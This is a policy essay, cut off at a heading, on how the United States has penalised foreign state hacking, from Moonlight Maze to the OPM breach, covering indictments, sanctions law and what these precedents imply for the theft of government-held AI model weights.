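# How the United States has penalised state hacking of government and corporate targets, and what that implies for stolen AI model weights

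## Two kinds of state espionage, and the answer to early intrusions

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into American companies to steal business secrets. The Obama administration later concluded that Chinese hackers had copied the personnel records of millions of federal employees, but in the summer of 2015 it decided not to blame China in public.

Foreign states have spied on the United States through computer networks for about forty years. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022), a study from the research organisation RAND, dates the first documented case to the mid-1980s, when a hacker in West Germany searched the network of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for nuclear secrets to pass to Soviet intelligence. The US government has answered some later intrusions with a penalty, meaning a harm that it imposes on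 the responsible state, its organisations or its people. It has answered others with repairs, such as new passwords and better monitoring, and said nothing publicly. Such repairs are not penalties because they do no harm to the state that broke in. The record of which intrusions the government penalised is also a guide to what a foreign state could expect if it stole an advanced AI model from a computer that the US government controls.

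### Traditional and commercial espionage

American officials sort state spying by its purpose. Traditional espionage is spying on another government for political, military or security ends. States do it and expect others to do it to them. Commercial espionage is stealing business secrets to give a state's own companies an advantage, and the United States says it does not do this. John Carlin, then the Justice Department's senior official for national security, said in May 2014 that, as a general matter, American agencies do not take information from foreign companies and give it to American ones (The Diplomat, *How the US Is Trying to Shape Norms in Cyberspace*).

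Under the rule, the kind of espionage depends on what happens to the stolen information, not on who the victim is. An American agency may break into a foreign company for strategic reasons, provided that no American firm gets the results. A foreign army that copies missile designs from an American contractor is also conducting traditional espionage, even though it stole from a company. The purpose of a theft usually matches the type of victim, which makes the two easy to confuse.

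Chinese officials have accused Washington of a double standard. The charge gained force after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents on American surveillance leaked by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The Diplomat recounts that further evidence of American spying on economic targets in Europe emerged in April 2015. Washington could reply that it wanted strategic information and passed none of it to American firms, which may well be true, but a foreign company that finds American spies in its network cannot check where its files went. The United States also gives up little by following the rule, because American companies already lead many of the industries in question and the rule still allows spying on governments, at which American agencies excel. In China, where the state owns many of the large companies, national and commercial advantage are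 much harder to separate.

Once officials have classed an intrusion as traditional espionage, they may never discuss a penalty. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* reports, for example, that officials told the committee they learned in 2016 of a Russian intrusion into the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party's national organisation, and first took it for ordinary intelligence collection. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, considered it a matter for the FBI and the campaigns and saw no reason to involve the National Security Council directly. The administration engaged fully only after new intelligence showed a Russian campaign to influence the election.

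### What a government can do to hackers who stay at home

A spy who works through a computer network doesn't have to enter the country he spies on, and his own government can protect him from arrest. This rules out the usual response to espionage, which is to catch the spy or send him home. Hodgson and colleagues sort the remaining responses into five groups.

- Economic measures are chiefly sanctions, orders that freeze the property of named people or bodies and forbid Americans to deal with them, often with a visa ban as well. Losing access to American banks can ruin a trading company. It hardly touches a salaried intelligence officer who keeps no money abroad.
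- Diplomatic measures run from a demarche, a formal protest from one government to another, up to expelling officials or recalling an ambassador. Expulsion weakens the other state's embassy, and its spies there, while the hackers carry on at their desks.
- Intelligence measures include tracking hacking groups, covert action, and publishing malware so that defenders elsewhere can recognise it. Publication forces the hackers to rebuild their tools. Counterintelligence officers can also plant false documents for the thieves to find.
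- Law enforcement can seize assets, shut down servers by court order, and prosecute. Since a state will hardly surrender its own officers, the practical instrument is the indictment, a formal criminal charge by a grand jury, which does not require that the accused be in custody. It puts names and evidence before the public and makes foreign travel risky for the people it names.
- Military measures range from hunting for intruders on American or allied networks to offensive operations against the hackers' own machines, and in principle to conventional force. An offensive operation can reach into the other country, with a corresponding risk of escalation.

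Most of these responses have drawbacks for the country that uses them, and the agencies that would be affected tend to object. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, described such objections to the Senate Intelligence Committee when recalling the debate over Russia in late 2016. The State Department expected Moscow to retaliate by expelling Americans from an embassy whose staff was already smaller than Russia's presence in the United States. Intelligence agencies worried about naming Russian intelligence services in a sanctions order. The Defense Department and the NSA feared that cyber operations would reveal secret methods. Treasury thought the remaining economic measures would also hurt the United States or its European allies.

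Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by making the actor expect a penalty. It works only if the victim can identify the intruder and is willing to act, and if the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain, which can be large for a good intelligence haul. Attribution, a government's statement of who carried out an intrusion, can be public or private. A private accusation is enough for a protest or a threat, but sanctions need a public one. On the White House's *On-the-Record Conference Call* (2015) about a new sanctions order, a Treasury official said that his office always names its targets publicly and publishes the unclassified part of the case. The standard of proof is fairly low, a reasonable basis to believe that the target did it, but the evidence the government publishes may reveal to the other side how American agencies found out.

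Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Encryption, isolated networks and quick detection of intruders all serve this purpose. Planted false documents do too, because a thief gains less from files he cannot trust. Denial requires no public accusation or quarrel with a foreign government, which helps explain why officials have so often settled for it.

Both ideas apply to the theft of an AI model. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, until the outputs are good. The weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training. The owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. Government-held weights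 are weights on machines that a government controls, whether it owns the model or holds a company's copy. A spy who took them would be robbing a government, as in traditional espionage, but companies in his own country could use what he took.

### The RAND study

After the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, a Russian operation that reached nine federal agencies through a software update, Hodgson and colleagues examined what responses to earlier intrusions had achieved. Their study, written for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, covers five intrusions into US government networks between the late 1990s and 2015, three by Russia and two by China. They read the public record on each and, in 2021, interviewed ten people who had taken part in the events. They used no classified sources. Five interviewees spoke about the 2015 theft of federal personnel records, but only one spoke about Titan Rain,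 a Chinese campaign of the early 2000s.

Since nobody expects Russia or China to stop spying, Hodgson and colleagues count smaller changes as success, such as fewer operations, less sensitive targets, or copying files rather than altering or destroying them. By that measure, they found that American responses had little effect on either country, except in 2015, when Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement shortly after the theft of the personnel records. They add that the lack of response appears to have emboldened both states.

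The first finding is limited because the United States imposed almost no penalty in the other four cases, so they cannot show whether a penalty would have worked. The claim that this restraint emboldened the spies is based on the spying having grown after Washington did little. It would probably have grown anyway, as governments moved more of their work onto networks and Russia and China trained more hackers. The study would also miss any secret retaliation. Because every victim in it is a government agency, it cannot by itself show that the United States treats thefts from companies differently. The study is most useful for the reasons officials gave for holding back.

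### Moonlight Maze

In October 1996 investigators detected intruders on military systems, including those of an Air Force range in New Mexico. By January 1998 they had followed a trail to an internet provider in Russia, and that July the FBI opened an investigation under the code name Moonlight Maze. The intruders had entered the Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department, and the Los Alamos and Sandia nuclear laboratories, among others. Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, told a Senate subcommittee in October 1999 that the intruders had taken unclassified but sensitive material on defence research, such as contracts and bidding documents. *Newsweek* reported that they might also have taken naval codes and missile-guidance data. By one later estimate, the stolen pages would make a pile three times as high as the Washington Monument.

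The United States responded mostly by investigating. An interagency group set up a decoy website, and when the hackers copied files from it, they also copied a hidden beacon that investigators could track. In April 1999 an FBI team went to Moscow. Russian investigators were surprisingly helpful until their country's intelligence service denied involvement, and then the help stopped. The intrusions also paused, but two months after the trip a military unit found new ones, with code that was harder to break. Telling Moscow what the Americans had seen may have led the hackers to hide better, though Hodgson and colleagues rightly say that nobody has established the causal link.

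In 2000 the State Department formally pressed Russia for help, and in May 2001 it confirmed that it had delivered a demarche. The public record contains no other measure against Russia. Officials lacked proof that the Russian state was behind the intrusions, because they had only a set of Russian internet addresses, which anyone might have used. One official told Hodgson and colleagues that the government did not consider retaliation partly because American agencies were doing the same thing, "more of it and more effectively", and it did not want to draw attention to that.

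### Titan Rain

The Titan Rain intrusions began in the early 2000s and became public in 2005. Hackers whom investigators traced to China entered unclassified systems at the Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, at several army commands, and at defence contractors. A US Air Force general said in 2006 that they had taken 10 to 20 terabytes from the Pentagon's unclassified network. The stolen data included software for planning air missions and schematics for aerospace propulsion.

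Exactly who carried out the campaign is less certain. The security researcher Thomas Rid, working from leaked NSA documents, ties parts of it to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. But in 2005 an analyst at Sandia had traced the campaign to Guangdong province, more than 1,200 kilometres from the unit's headquarters in Shanghai. American officials blamed China in private but would not do so in public. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless.

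Hodgson and colleagues found little direct response. Their one interviewee described early confusion and panic. Nobody had settled which agency had the authority to respond, and most of the technical skill sat inside the NSA, where the military could not use it. Officials also judged that theft that caused no damage did not warrant strong measures. In 2008 the Bush administration launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative to detect and block intrusions across the government. This was deterrence by denial, which made intrusions harder but did not otherwise penalise China.

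### Agent.btz

In October 2008 the NSA found malware called Agent.btz on the Pentagon's classified networks in the area of Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It had arrived on removable storage that people carried between unclassified and classified machines. By the available accounts, it never managed to send secrets out. The NSA and the Defense Department traced it to Russia, and one former official said it tried to contact a listening post of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The government did not officially say who was responsible.

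The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took 14 months, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide. Military cyber officers also proposed using offensive tools to neutralise the malware on non-military networks, including those in other countries. Senior officials refused because they judged that Agent.btz looked like espionage and did not justify such an aggressive step. The Justice Department also worried about the legal precedent, and the CIA did not want the military interfering in its operations abroad.

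Embarrassment played a part too. "We did this to ourselves", one official told Hodgson and colleagues, who doubted that Russia had aimed at the classified networks. Another thought that Moscow wanted intelligence on Afghanistan. The episode did push Robert Gates, the defence secretary, to order the creation of US Cyber Command in June 2009. This gave the country a body for future offensive operations, but Hodgson and colleagues saw no appreciable effect on Russian spying.

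### The White House and State Department, 2014

In 2014 hackers got into the State Department's unclassified network and from there into the White House's. They read some of Obama's emails, and *Russian Hackers Read Obama's Unclassified Emails, Officials Say* (Schmidt and Sanger, 2015) reported that the breach was much more serious than the government had admitted. The White House confirmed an intrusion but said it had not affected classified information, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Hackers Read Obama's Unclassified E-Mails Last Year* (2015). Both institutions shut down part of their email systems, which left diplomats in the nuclear talks with Iran using personal accounts. When defenders tried to remove the hackers, the hackers fought to stay, which officials had not seen before.

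Security firms blamed a group they called CozyDuke or the Dukes, which researchers link to Russian intelligence. Anonymous officials also blamed Russia. The White House refused to name a culprit, and its spokesman, Josh Earnest, said that doing so was not in the country's interest. Former officials told Hodgson and colleagues that the intruders' tools were plainly for collecting intelligence and destroyed nothing, that nobody knew how an exchange of cyber operations might escalate, and that publicly blaming a state would have put the government under pressure to act. So the silence was partly a way to avoid the question of a penalty. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) treats the breach as part of a series of Russian intelligence-gathering operations going back to Moonlight Maze, and expects Russia and the United States to keep gathering information this way.

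Hodgson and colleagues write that the breach brought no significant response beyond economic sanctions on individual actors. They are referring to Executive Order 13694, which Obama signed on 1 April 2015, though elsewhere in the same study they call its connection with the breach unclear. The order set out who could face sanctions but named no one. Daniel told reporters on the White House call that day that the administration was announcing no designations, the official term for putting someone on a sanctions list. The U.S. Treasury Department told Congress in its *Periodic Report on the National Emergency* (2015) that there had still been none by 9 September. The Federation of American Scientists (2016), which obtained a copy of the report under the Freedom of Information Act, contrasted this with the indictments of Chinese and Iranian hackers. At the end of June 2016, Martin and Inserra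 wrote in *Obama's Cyber Executive Order Remains Unused* (2016) that nobody had yet applied the order.

*Executive Order 13757* (Obama, 2016) added the first names in late December 2016, in connection with that year's election. They were two Russian agencies, the GRU (military intelligence) and the FSB, along with three Russian organisations and four GRU officers. Treasury listed two more Russians in what GovInfo records as a parallel action. The SVR was not among those listed, though Washington publicly identified this Russian foreign intelligence service with the Dukes in 2021. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that she had asked agencies for targets linked to the cyber activity of 2016, which suggests that the FSB was not listed as a late answer to the 2014 intrusions.

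The wording of the 2015 order further weakens the supposed link. Its clause on theft covers trade secrets, personal identifiers and financial information, and only where someone takes them "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". An intelligence service that copies a president's email to learn what he thinks falls outside it. A determined lawyer might have tried another clause, on harm to computers that support critical infrastructure, since government facilities count as a critical sector, but nobody seems to have done so. On the public record, the 2014 breach drew no penalty, and the order that supposedly punished it made the distinction between commercial and traditional espionage part of sanctions law.

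### The case against commercial theft, 2010 to 2013

Over the same years, theft from companies was becoming a public grievance, and the first prominent accusation came from a company. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property, and that at least twenty other large companies had also been targets. The case was not purely commercial, because Google reported that the hackers had also targeted the email accounts of Chinese human-rights activists. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, publicly asked Beijing for an explanation. Google had publicly pointed to China, which the US government had declined to do over Titan Rain.

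The government followed in October 2011, when the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive, which coordinated American work against foreign spies, told Congress in an unclassified report that Chinese actors were the world's most active and persistent perpetrators of economic espionage. It also accused Russia. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a long technical report on one hacking group. Mandiant concluded that the group was Unit 61398 of the PLA and that it had stolen data from at least 141 organisations, in 20 industries, since 2006. Because a private firm had published the evidence, officials could discuss it without exposing the NSA's methods, a risk that had been one of the usual reasons for silence.

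In 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking American companies. If Rid is right about Titan Rain, the same unit had already stolen from the Pentagon. This is about as close as the early record comes to a comparison of American responses to the same thief with different victims. The comparison is imperfect because the trail to Guangdong casts doubt on Rid's attribution, and because American investigators and lawyers learned a good deal in the decade between the two responses.

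The pressure on Beijing peaked in the spring of 2013, ahead of a June summit between Obama and Xi. In May, according to Brookings' *Moving Past Snowden*, the Pentagon for the first time blamed China for a string of intrusions. The same month a commission led by Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China, and Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, estimated that intellectual property theft cost the United States over $300 billion a year, about as much as it earned from exports to Asia. On 1 June Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary, rebuked China at a security conference in Singapore, and an official announced that a joint working group on cybersecurity would meet in July. Within days newspapers published the first of Snowden's documents, and the campaign stalled until the charges of May 2014.

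## 2014 to April 2015: charges and sanctions for attacks on companies

A federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted five Chinese military hackers on 1 May 2014, and the charges stayed under seal until 19 May. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, officials called them the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. All five men served in Unit 61398, the Shanghai unit that Mandiant had exposed in 2013. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014* misprints the unit's number as 61938.

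According to the prosecutors, Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang and Wen Xinyu did the hacking, while Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui managed the internet domains used for it. The indictment, the U.S. District Court's *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), describes their method. An officer sent a spearphishing email, which appears to come from a colleague or another trusted sender. The attachment or link installed a backdoor, which then contacted a computer elsewhere in the United States that the hackers had already taken over. Working through such computers hid the trail to China, but the officers kept Shanghai office hours. At one internet provider, they switched their domains on at the start of the working day, off at lunchtime, and off again for the evening and the weekend. The last act in the indictment dates from April 2014, 14 months after Mandiant had named the unit.

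### The six victims

The indictment has 31 counts. One is a conspiracy that covers all six victims, and each of the other 30 concerns a single victim.

| Victim | Its business or dispute with China | What the hackers took | Counts of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (nuclear reactors) | Building four reactors for a state-owned company and negotiating over more | Piping designs and executives' emails | 17 |
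| United Steelworkers (trade union) | Campaigning for duties on Chinese imports | Emails about trade strategy | 6 |
| Allegheny Technologies (specialty metals) | Partner, competitor and legal opponent of a state-owned steel company | Usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 employees | 5 |
| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers | 2 |
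| SolarWorld (US subsidiaries of a German solar company) | Lead petitioner in a trade case against Chinese manufacturers | Thousands of emails and files on finances, production and legal strategy | 0 |
| Alcoa (aluminium) | Partner of a state-owned company in buying into a foreign mining company | At least 2,907 emails and about 863 attachments | 0 |

Only two of the 31 counts allege trade secret theft, and both concern the same Westinghouse file. The others are for breaking into computers, damaging them or misusing employees' identities. SolarWorld has no count of its own, probably because its computers were in Oregon and California, outside the Pittsburgh court's district. The Alcoa theft dates from 2008, beyond the usual five-year limit for federal charges.

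Prosecutors had Mandiant's long list of victims to choose from, and they picked companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy, plus a union, but no government agency. The national-security blogger Marcy Wheeler noted in emptywheel's *US Indicts Chinese Hackers for Stealing Information on Trade Negotiations* that the case came from Pittsburgh rather than eastern Virginia, where the defence industry complains more loudly about hacking. She suspected that the local US attorney, David Hickton, had political ambitions. The choice of victims also made the case easier to present as commercial espionage, since stolen weapons designs would have looked like ordinary military spying.

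### From the intrusion to the Chinese company

The Westinghouse case shows what a Chinese company could gain. In July 2007, after two years of talks, Westinghouse signed contracts to build four AP1000 reactors in China for a state-owned company that the Justice Department calls only SOE-1. The AP1000's safety features had taken 15 years to develop. The contracts gave SOE-1 some of the technology, but it could not export components for reactors that would compete with Westinghouse's, and it needed approval before sharing the technology with anyone outside an agreed list.

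On 6 May 2010 Sun broke into a Westinghouse computer and copied wd.rar, a file of specifications for the reactor's pipes, their supports and their routes through the buildings. A competitor could have used it to build a similar plant without paying to design the piping. Sun also took network passwords for later use.

By that autumn Westinghouse was negotiating with SOE-1 over more reactors, and it hoped to finish before a Chinese state visit to Washington in January 2011. Sun broke in again on 30 December, 3 January and 5 January and copied senior managers' emails, including the chief executive's. Many of these emails set out Westinghouse's strategy for reaching an agreement and discussed SOE-1 as a possible future competitor. The hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes of data from the company over about two years, roughly 700,000 pages.

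SOE-1 could have used the designs without the contract's limits, and could have learned from the emails how far Westinghouse was prepared to go. It is unknown whether SOE-1 received either. Prosecutors did not describe a handover, and the charges did not depend on one. The economic espionage count names China as the beneficiary, and the trade-secret count refers only to someone other than Westinghouse.

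The indictment has firmer evidence of a commercial link in the steel industry. Between 2006 and at least 2009, Unit 61398 assigned Huang to do programming for another state-owned company, SOE-2. The work included building a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, with information about American companies. SOE-2 was fighting trade cases against U.S. Steel and was both a partner and a competitor of Allegheny. This work plainly served more than national defence, even if prosecutors could not trace each stolen file to a buyer.

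### Was it all commercial espionage?

Reactor designs fit the American definition of commercial espionage well, but much of the other material concerned trade disputes. SolarWorld pointed out that four of the six victims had filed trade cases against Chinese state-sponsored industries, according to New Equipment Digest's *Solar Company Says China's Cyber-Espionage Causes Trade Struggles* (2014). Wheeler's title describes the whole indictment in terms of trade disputes.

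The Steelworkers union fits the official label least well of all the victims, because it has no product for a Chinese factory to copy. On 31 January 2012 the union's president called on the US government to protect American makers of car parts from Chinese trade practices, and the same day Wen copied a week of emails from six senior staff. On 5 March the president urged Congress to pass a bill allowing duties on subsidised Chinese goods. Two days later Wen took more material, including the union's plans in case the bill passed and a decision, not yet public, to let certain tariffs on Chinese companies lapse.

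A Chinese trade ministry would want this information as much as a Chinese steel company would. It is also similar to what the United States allows its own agencies to collect from foreign companies as well as governments. Critics therefore saw Washington as prosecuting Chinese officers for work much like its own. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Qin Gang, went further and called China a victim of severe American "cybertheft, wiretapping and surveillance", according to DW's *China summons US ambassador*.

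The objection is weaker for SolarWorld. Its opponents in the trade case were Chinese manufacturers, which would have to bear any duties. The hackers took privileged messages between SolarWorld and its lawyers, and confidential answers to the Commerce Department that the manufacturers had no right to see. They also took cash-flow spreadsheets, from which a competitor could estimate how long SolarWorld would survive a market shock, and detailed production costs, which would help it undercut SolarWorld's prices. That is commercial information by any ordinary standard, and officials had good grounds for the label overall. But they also applied it to the theft of the union's emails, where the commercial purpose is mostly inferred from the timing.

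### What the charges cost each side

The officers faced up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage alone, but nobody expected them to be arraigned. The Los Angeles Times (2014) quoted one assessment that the charges harmed China "somewhat", mainly through diplomatic trouble and loss of face. Foreign travel became riskier for the officers. Prosecutors published their names, photographs, online aliases and work address, and the FBI put them on its "Most Wanted" list, as Business Standard noted.

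The Council on Foreign Relations, in its *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014), describes the charges as part of an effort to establish an international norm against commercial cyber espionage. McKune observed in *US Indictment of Chinese Military Hackers* (2014) that governments had usually kept such disputes to confidential meetings between senior officials. A public indictment allowed the United States to support its distinction between commercial and national-security espionage with evidence, even if no one ever stood trial.

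The same day, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014) accused the United States of deliberately fabricating the facts and demanded that it withdraw the charges. China also suspended the two governments' working group on cybersecurity, blaming an American "lack of sincerity", according to China Daily's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US to protest cyber theft* (2014). The first consequence for the United States was the loss of a forum for discussing the problem.

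Within days of the charges, China announced security checks on foreign technology products. Suppliers that failed could lose access to the Chinese market. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cisco and IBM Feel the Heat as China Gets Tough* reported that many people saw the checks as a response to the charges, and that the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, said the charges did not justify retaliation against American businesses. Bloomberg then reported that the Chinese government was pushing banks to replace their IBM servers. *China attacks, then backs off, U.S. consultants* (Cendrowski, 2014) recounts a *Financial Times* story, published six days after the charges were announced, that Beijing had barred state-owned companies from hiring McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and other American consultants. The title indicates that China later eased off.

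It is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation. The Diplomat's *In Cyber Dispute With US, China Targets IBM, Cisco* (2014) describes the measures as economic retribution, starting with a ban on Microsoft's Windows 8 in government offices. But DW's *Breaking US dominance* dates that ban to mid-May, so officials may have decided on it before the charges became public. It also reports that China had threatened for some time to stop using IBM servers and Cisco routers. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Server Sinification Campaign for Import Substitution* treats the pressure on IBM as part of a broader drive to replace foreign technology with Chinese products. The charges probably gave Beijing an occasion to do what it already wanted to do. Even so, the charges were meant to protect American companies, and they had exposed others to losses in China.

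### Sony Pictures

In November 2014 hackers attacked Sony Pictures Entertainment, which was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. The hackers destroyed data, published stolen files and threatened cinemas that planned to show the film.

Obama promised a "proportional response" (quoted in Sillers, *Obama imposes new sanctions on North Korea in response to cyberattacks*, 2015). On 2 January 2015 he signed *Executive Order 13687* (Federal Register, 2015), which cites North Korea's "destructive, coercive cyber-related actions" of the previous two months but does not mention theft. The Treasury Department said the sanctions responded to a series of provocations, particularly the attack on Sony and the threats against cinemas and their audiences (quoted in Mondaq, *New US Sanctions Against North Korea*). Officials said the United States had never before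 imposed sanctions over a direct cyberattack on an American company (Dwyer, *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack*, 2015).

Treasury could list any official or agency of the North Korean government or its ruling party, without showing that the target was involved in the hacking. It named three organisations and ten officials. One organisation was the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence service that runs the country's cyber operations. The others were an arms exporter and a company that obtains technology for defence research. Two of the officials represented the arms exporter in southern Africa, according to Fox News' *Targets of Obama's sanctions on North Korea over Sony hack*. Sanction Law, a specialist website, reported that all three organisations were already under American sanctions and judged the new sanctions to be mainly a signal.

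The practical penalty was small, but it came within weeks, whereas prosecutors brought the PLA indictment eight years after the oldest acts it covered. It was easier to act quickly because the attack was public and frightening, and because North Korea had almost no trade with the United States and so could not retaliate against American companies as China had. Washington also had a North Korean sanctions programme ready to expand. Since the victim was a company, the response fits the idea that the United States protects companies more readily than its own agencies. But the stated grounds were destruction and coercion, so the case does not show how Washington would have treated a quiet theft of the studio's files.

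### Criminal law and stolen government records

The two main criminal statutes also allowed charges for thefts from the government, so the different treatment of government victims needs another explanation.

The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) describes the two offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Under Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, the thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in commerce. Section 1831, economic espionage, instead requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent it controls.

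Economic espionage under section 1831 does not require an economic benefit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, a page from a manual for prosecutors, cites a report from Congress under which a "reputational, strategic, or tactical benefit" is enough. A foreign officer who steals a missile design from an American manufacturer for his country's arsenal can therefore commit economic espionage under the law, although officials would call it traditional espionage.

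However, both sections apply only to trade secrets. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect the information, and it must have economic value because others do not know it. A president's emails or a file on an employee's security clearance would rarely meet that test, so prosecutors would usually need a different charge.

The U.S. Code's computer-crime statute, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2014), forbids anyone to obtain information from "any department or agency of the United States" by breaking into a computer. The basic maximum sentence is one year in prison, but it rises to five if the intruder sought commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. In the PLA case prosecutors alleged all three, with invasion of privacy as the civil wrong, so they could have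 sought the same five years without alleging a commercial motive. A separate clause provides up to ten years for a hacker who obtains information protected for reasons of defence or foreign relations and passes it on or keeps it.

The law therefore allowed prosecutors to charge the people behind Titan Rain or the 2014 State Department breach, if they could identify them and show their evidence in court. The same statute exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence agencies, but not spying by foreign ones. The restraint was a matter of policy as well as proof. Prosecuting foreign officers for breaking into government networks would invite other countries to charge the many American officers who do the same work.

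### Sanctions law

In December 2014 Congress gave the president the power to impose sanctions for theft from businesses. The law, published by GovInfo as section 1708 of title 50 of the US Code, lets him freeze the property of a foreign person who knowingly engages in, supports or benefits from significant economic or industrial espionage in cyberspace. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. The president could therefore sanction a company that used stolen files as well as the hacker who took them. He also had to report each year, through 2020, on the countries responsible and name the worst offenders.

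Congress defined the stolen information broadly, to include negotiating strategies, executive emails, internal financial data and source code, as long as the information is commercially valuable and its owner has tried to keep it confidential. That would cover most of what Unit 61398 took from Westinghouse and SolarWorld. The statute's definition of espionage does not require the thief to have a particular purpose, so a theft from a weapons manufacturer for military use could qualify. But American persons or companies must have developed the information, which, together with the requirement of commercial value, excludes most government records.

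In January 2015, Obama had to use an existing national emergency to act against North Korea. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13694* (2015), issued on 1 April, covered more kinds of attack and declared a new emergency over malicious cyber activity from any foreign country. It let Treasury, in consultation with the attorney general and the secretary of state, freeze the property of those responsible, and it barred them from entering the United States.

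A case had to pass two tests. The activity had to pose a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, which a large theft of government secrets might well do. It also had to cause, or aim to cause, one of four harms:

- Harm to a computer that supports critical infrastructure, government facilities included, or serious interference with the services it provides. A spy who only copies files, however, tries to leave everything running.
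- Serious interference with the services of a critical-infrastructure body itself, such as a power company. The same difficulty applies.
- A significant disruption of a computer or network. The White House's explanation, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, gives the example of flooding a system with traffic until it fails. Because the order covers effects as well as aims, a lawyer could perhaps count the days when the State Department shut down its own email to remove intruders.
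- A significant theft of money, financial information, personal identifiers or trade secrets, but only for "commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain".

Another clause let Treasury sanction a foreign company that received or used trade secrets knowing they had been stolen by computer, if the theft posed a threat of the same gravity. A state-owned exporter has far more to lose from a freeze on its property than a salaried army officer does. The clause would have closely fitted SOE-1 if it had knowingly used the Westinghouse designs. In *New Executive Order Allows for Sanctions*, the law firm Pillsbury wrote that the order could fill gaps in law enforcement and suggested that companies damaged by cyberattacks might use it.

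The theft clause was poorly suited to plain theft of government records. The Federal Register lists later amendments from 2016 and 2025, but the clause originally applied only to theft for advantage or gain, even when the stolen data were personal identifiers. Chinese hackers were already copying federal personnel files, which are full of such identifiers, from the Office of Personnel Management. The clause would have covered a criminal who stole the files to open credit cards, but not an intelligence service that used them to find people it could recruit or blackmail.

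## 2015: the theft of federal personnel records and the agreement with China

Two weeks after Obama signed the sanctions order of April 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) noticed an intruder in its network. The intruder had entered eleven months earlier and had since copied the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, the background investigations of 21.5 million people, and millions of fingerprints. American officials soon concluded that China was responsible. They usually tolerated traditional espionage against the government, but had to decide whether this theft was too large to tolerate.

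### Two intruders

The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year of interviews and document requests. It describes two intruders, Hacker X1 and Hacker X2, though either could have been a team. Krebs on Security (2016) gives the timeline.

On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that an intruder, X1, was copying data out of its network. OPM and US-CERT chose to leave X1 in the network for a while and watch, to gather intelligence. X1 then installed software to record the keystrokes of several database administrators and was getting close to the clearance files. On 27 May, in an operation they called the Big Bang, OPM and the Department of Homeland Security removed X1 from the network.

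X2 had already logged in on 7 May with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks for OPM, and had installed malware and a backdoor. Nobody had noticed, so the Big Bang left X2's access intact. X2 copied the records in three stages.

| Records | When X2 copied them | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigations for security clearances | July and August 2014 | 21.5 million |
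| Personnel files | December 2014 | 4.2 million |
| Fingerprints | From 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million |

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* breaks down the largest figure into 19.7 million people who had applied for a background investigation since 2000 and 1.8 million others, mainly their spouses and partners. The three groups overlap, and the total was a little over 22 million.

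OPM found the first sign of X2 on 15 April 2015. It disclosed the theft of the personnel files on 4 June and of the clearance records later that month. Its director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned soon after. The committee's staff concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach. Federal rules had long required proof of identity besides a password for remote logins, and enforcing that requirement would by itself have cut off X2's access. The staff also accused OPM of misleading the public about the damage. They were Republicans writing about a Democratic administration, but they drew on incident reports, emails and the records of OPM's contractors.

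The same government probably sponsored both intrusions. Federal News Network reported that the staff attributed the first to the Axiom Group and the second to Deep Panda, and thought the two intrusions were connected and possibly coordinated. Security researchers link both groups to China. The staff relied on similarities in malware and method, which are weaker evidence than an intercepted conversation. It remains unclear how the hackers first got in. Identity Week noted that the staff report dates the earliest access to July 2012, almost two years before anyone alerted OPM.

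### The value of a clearance file

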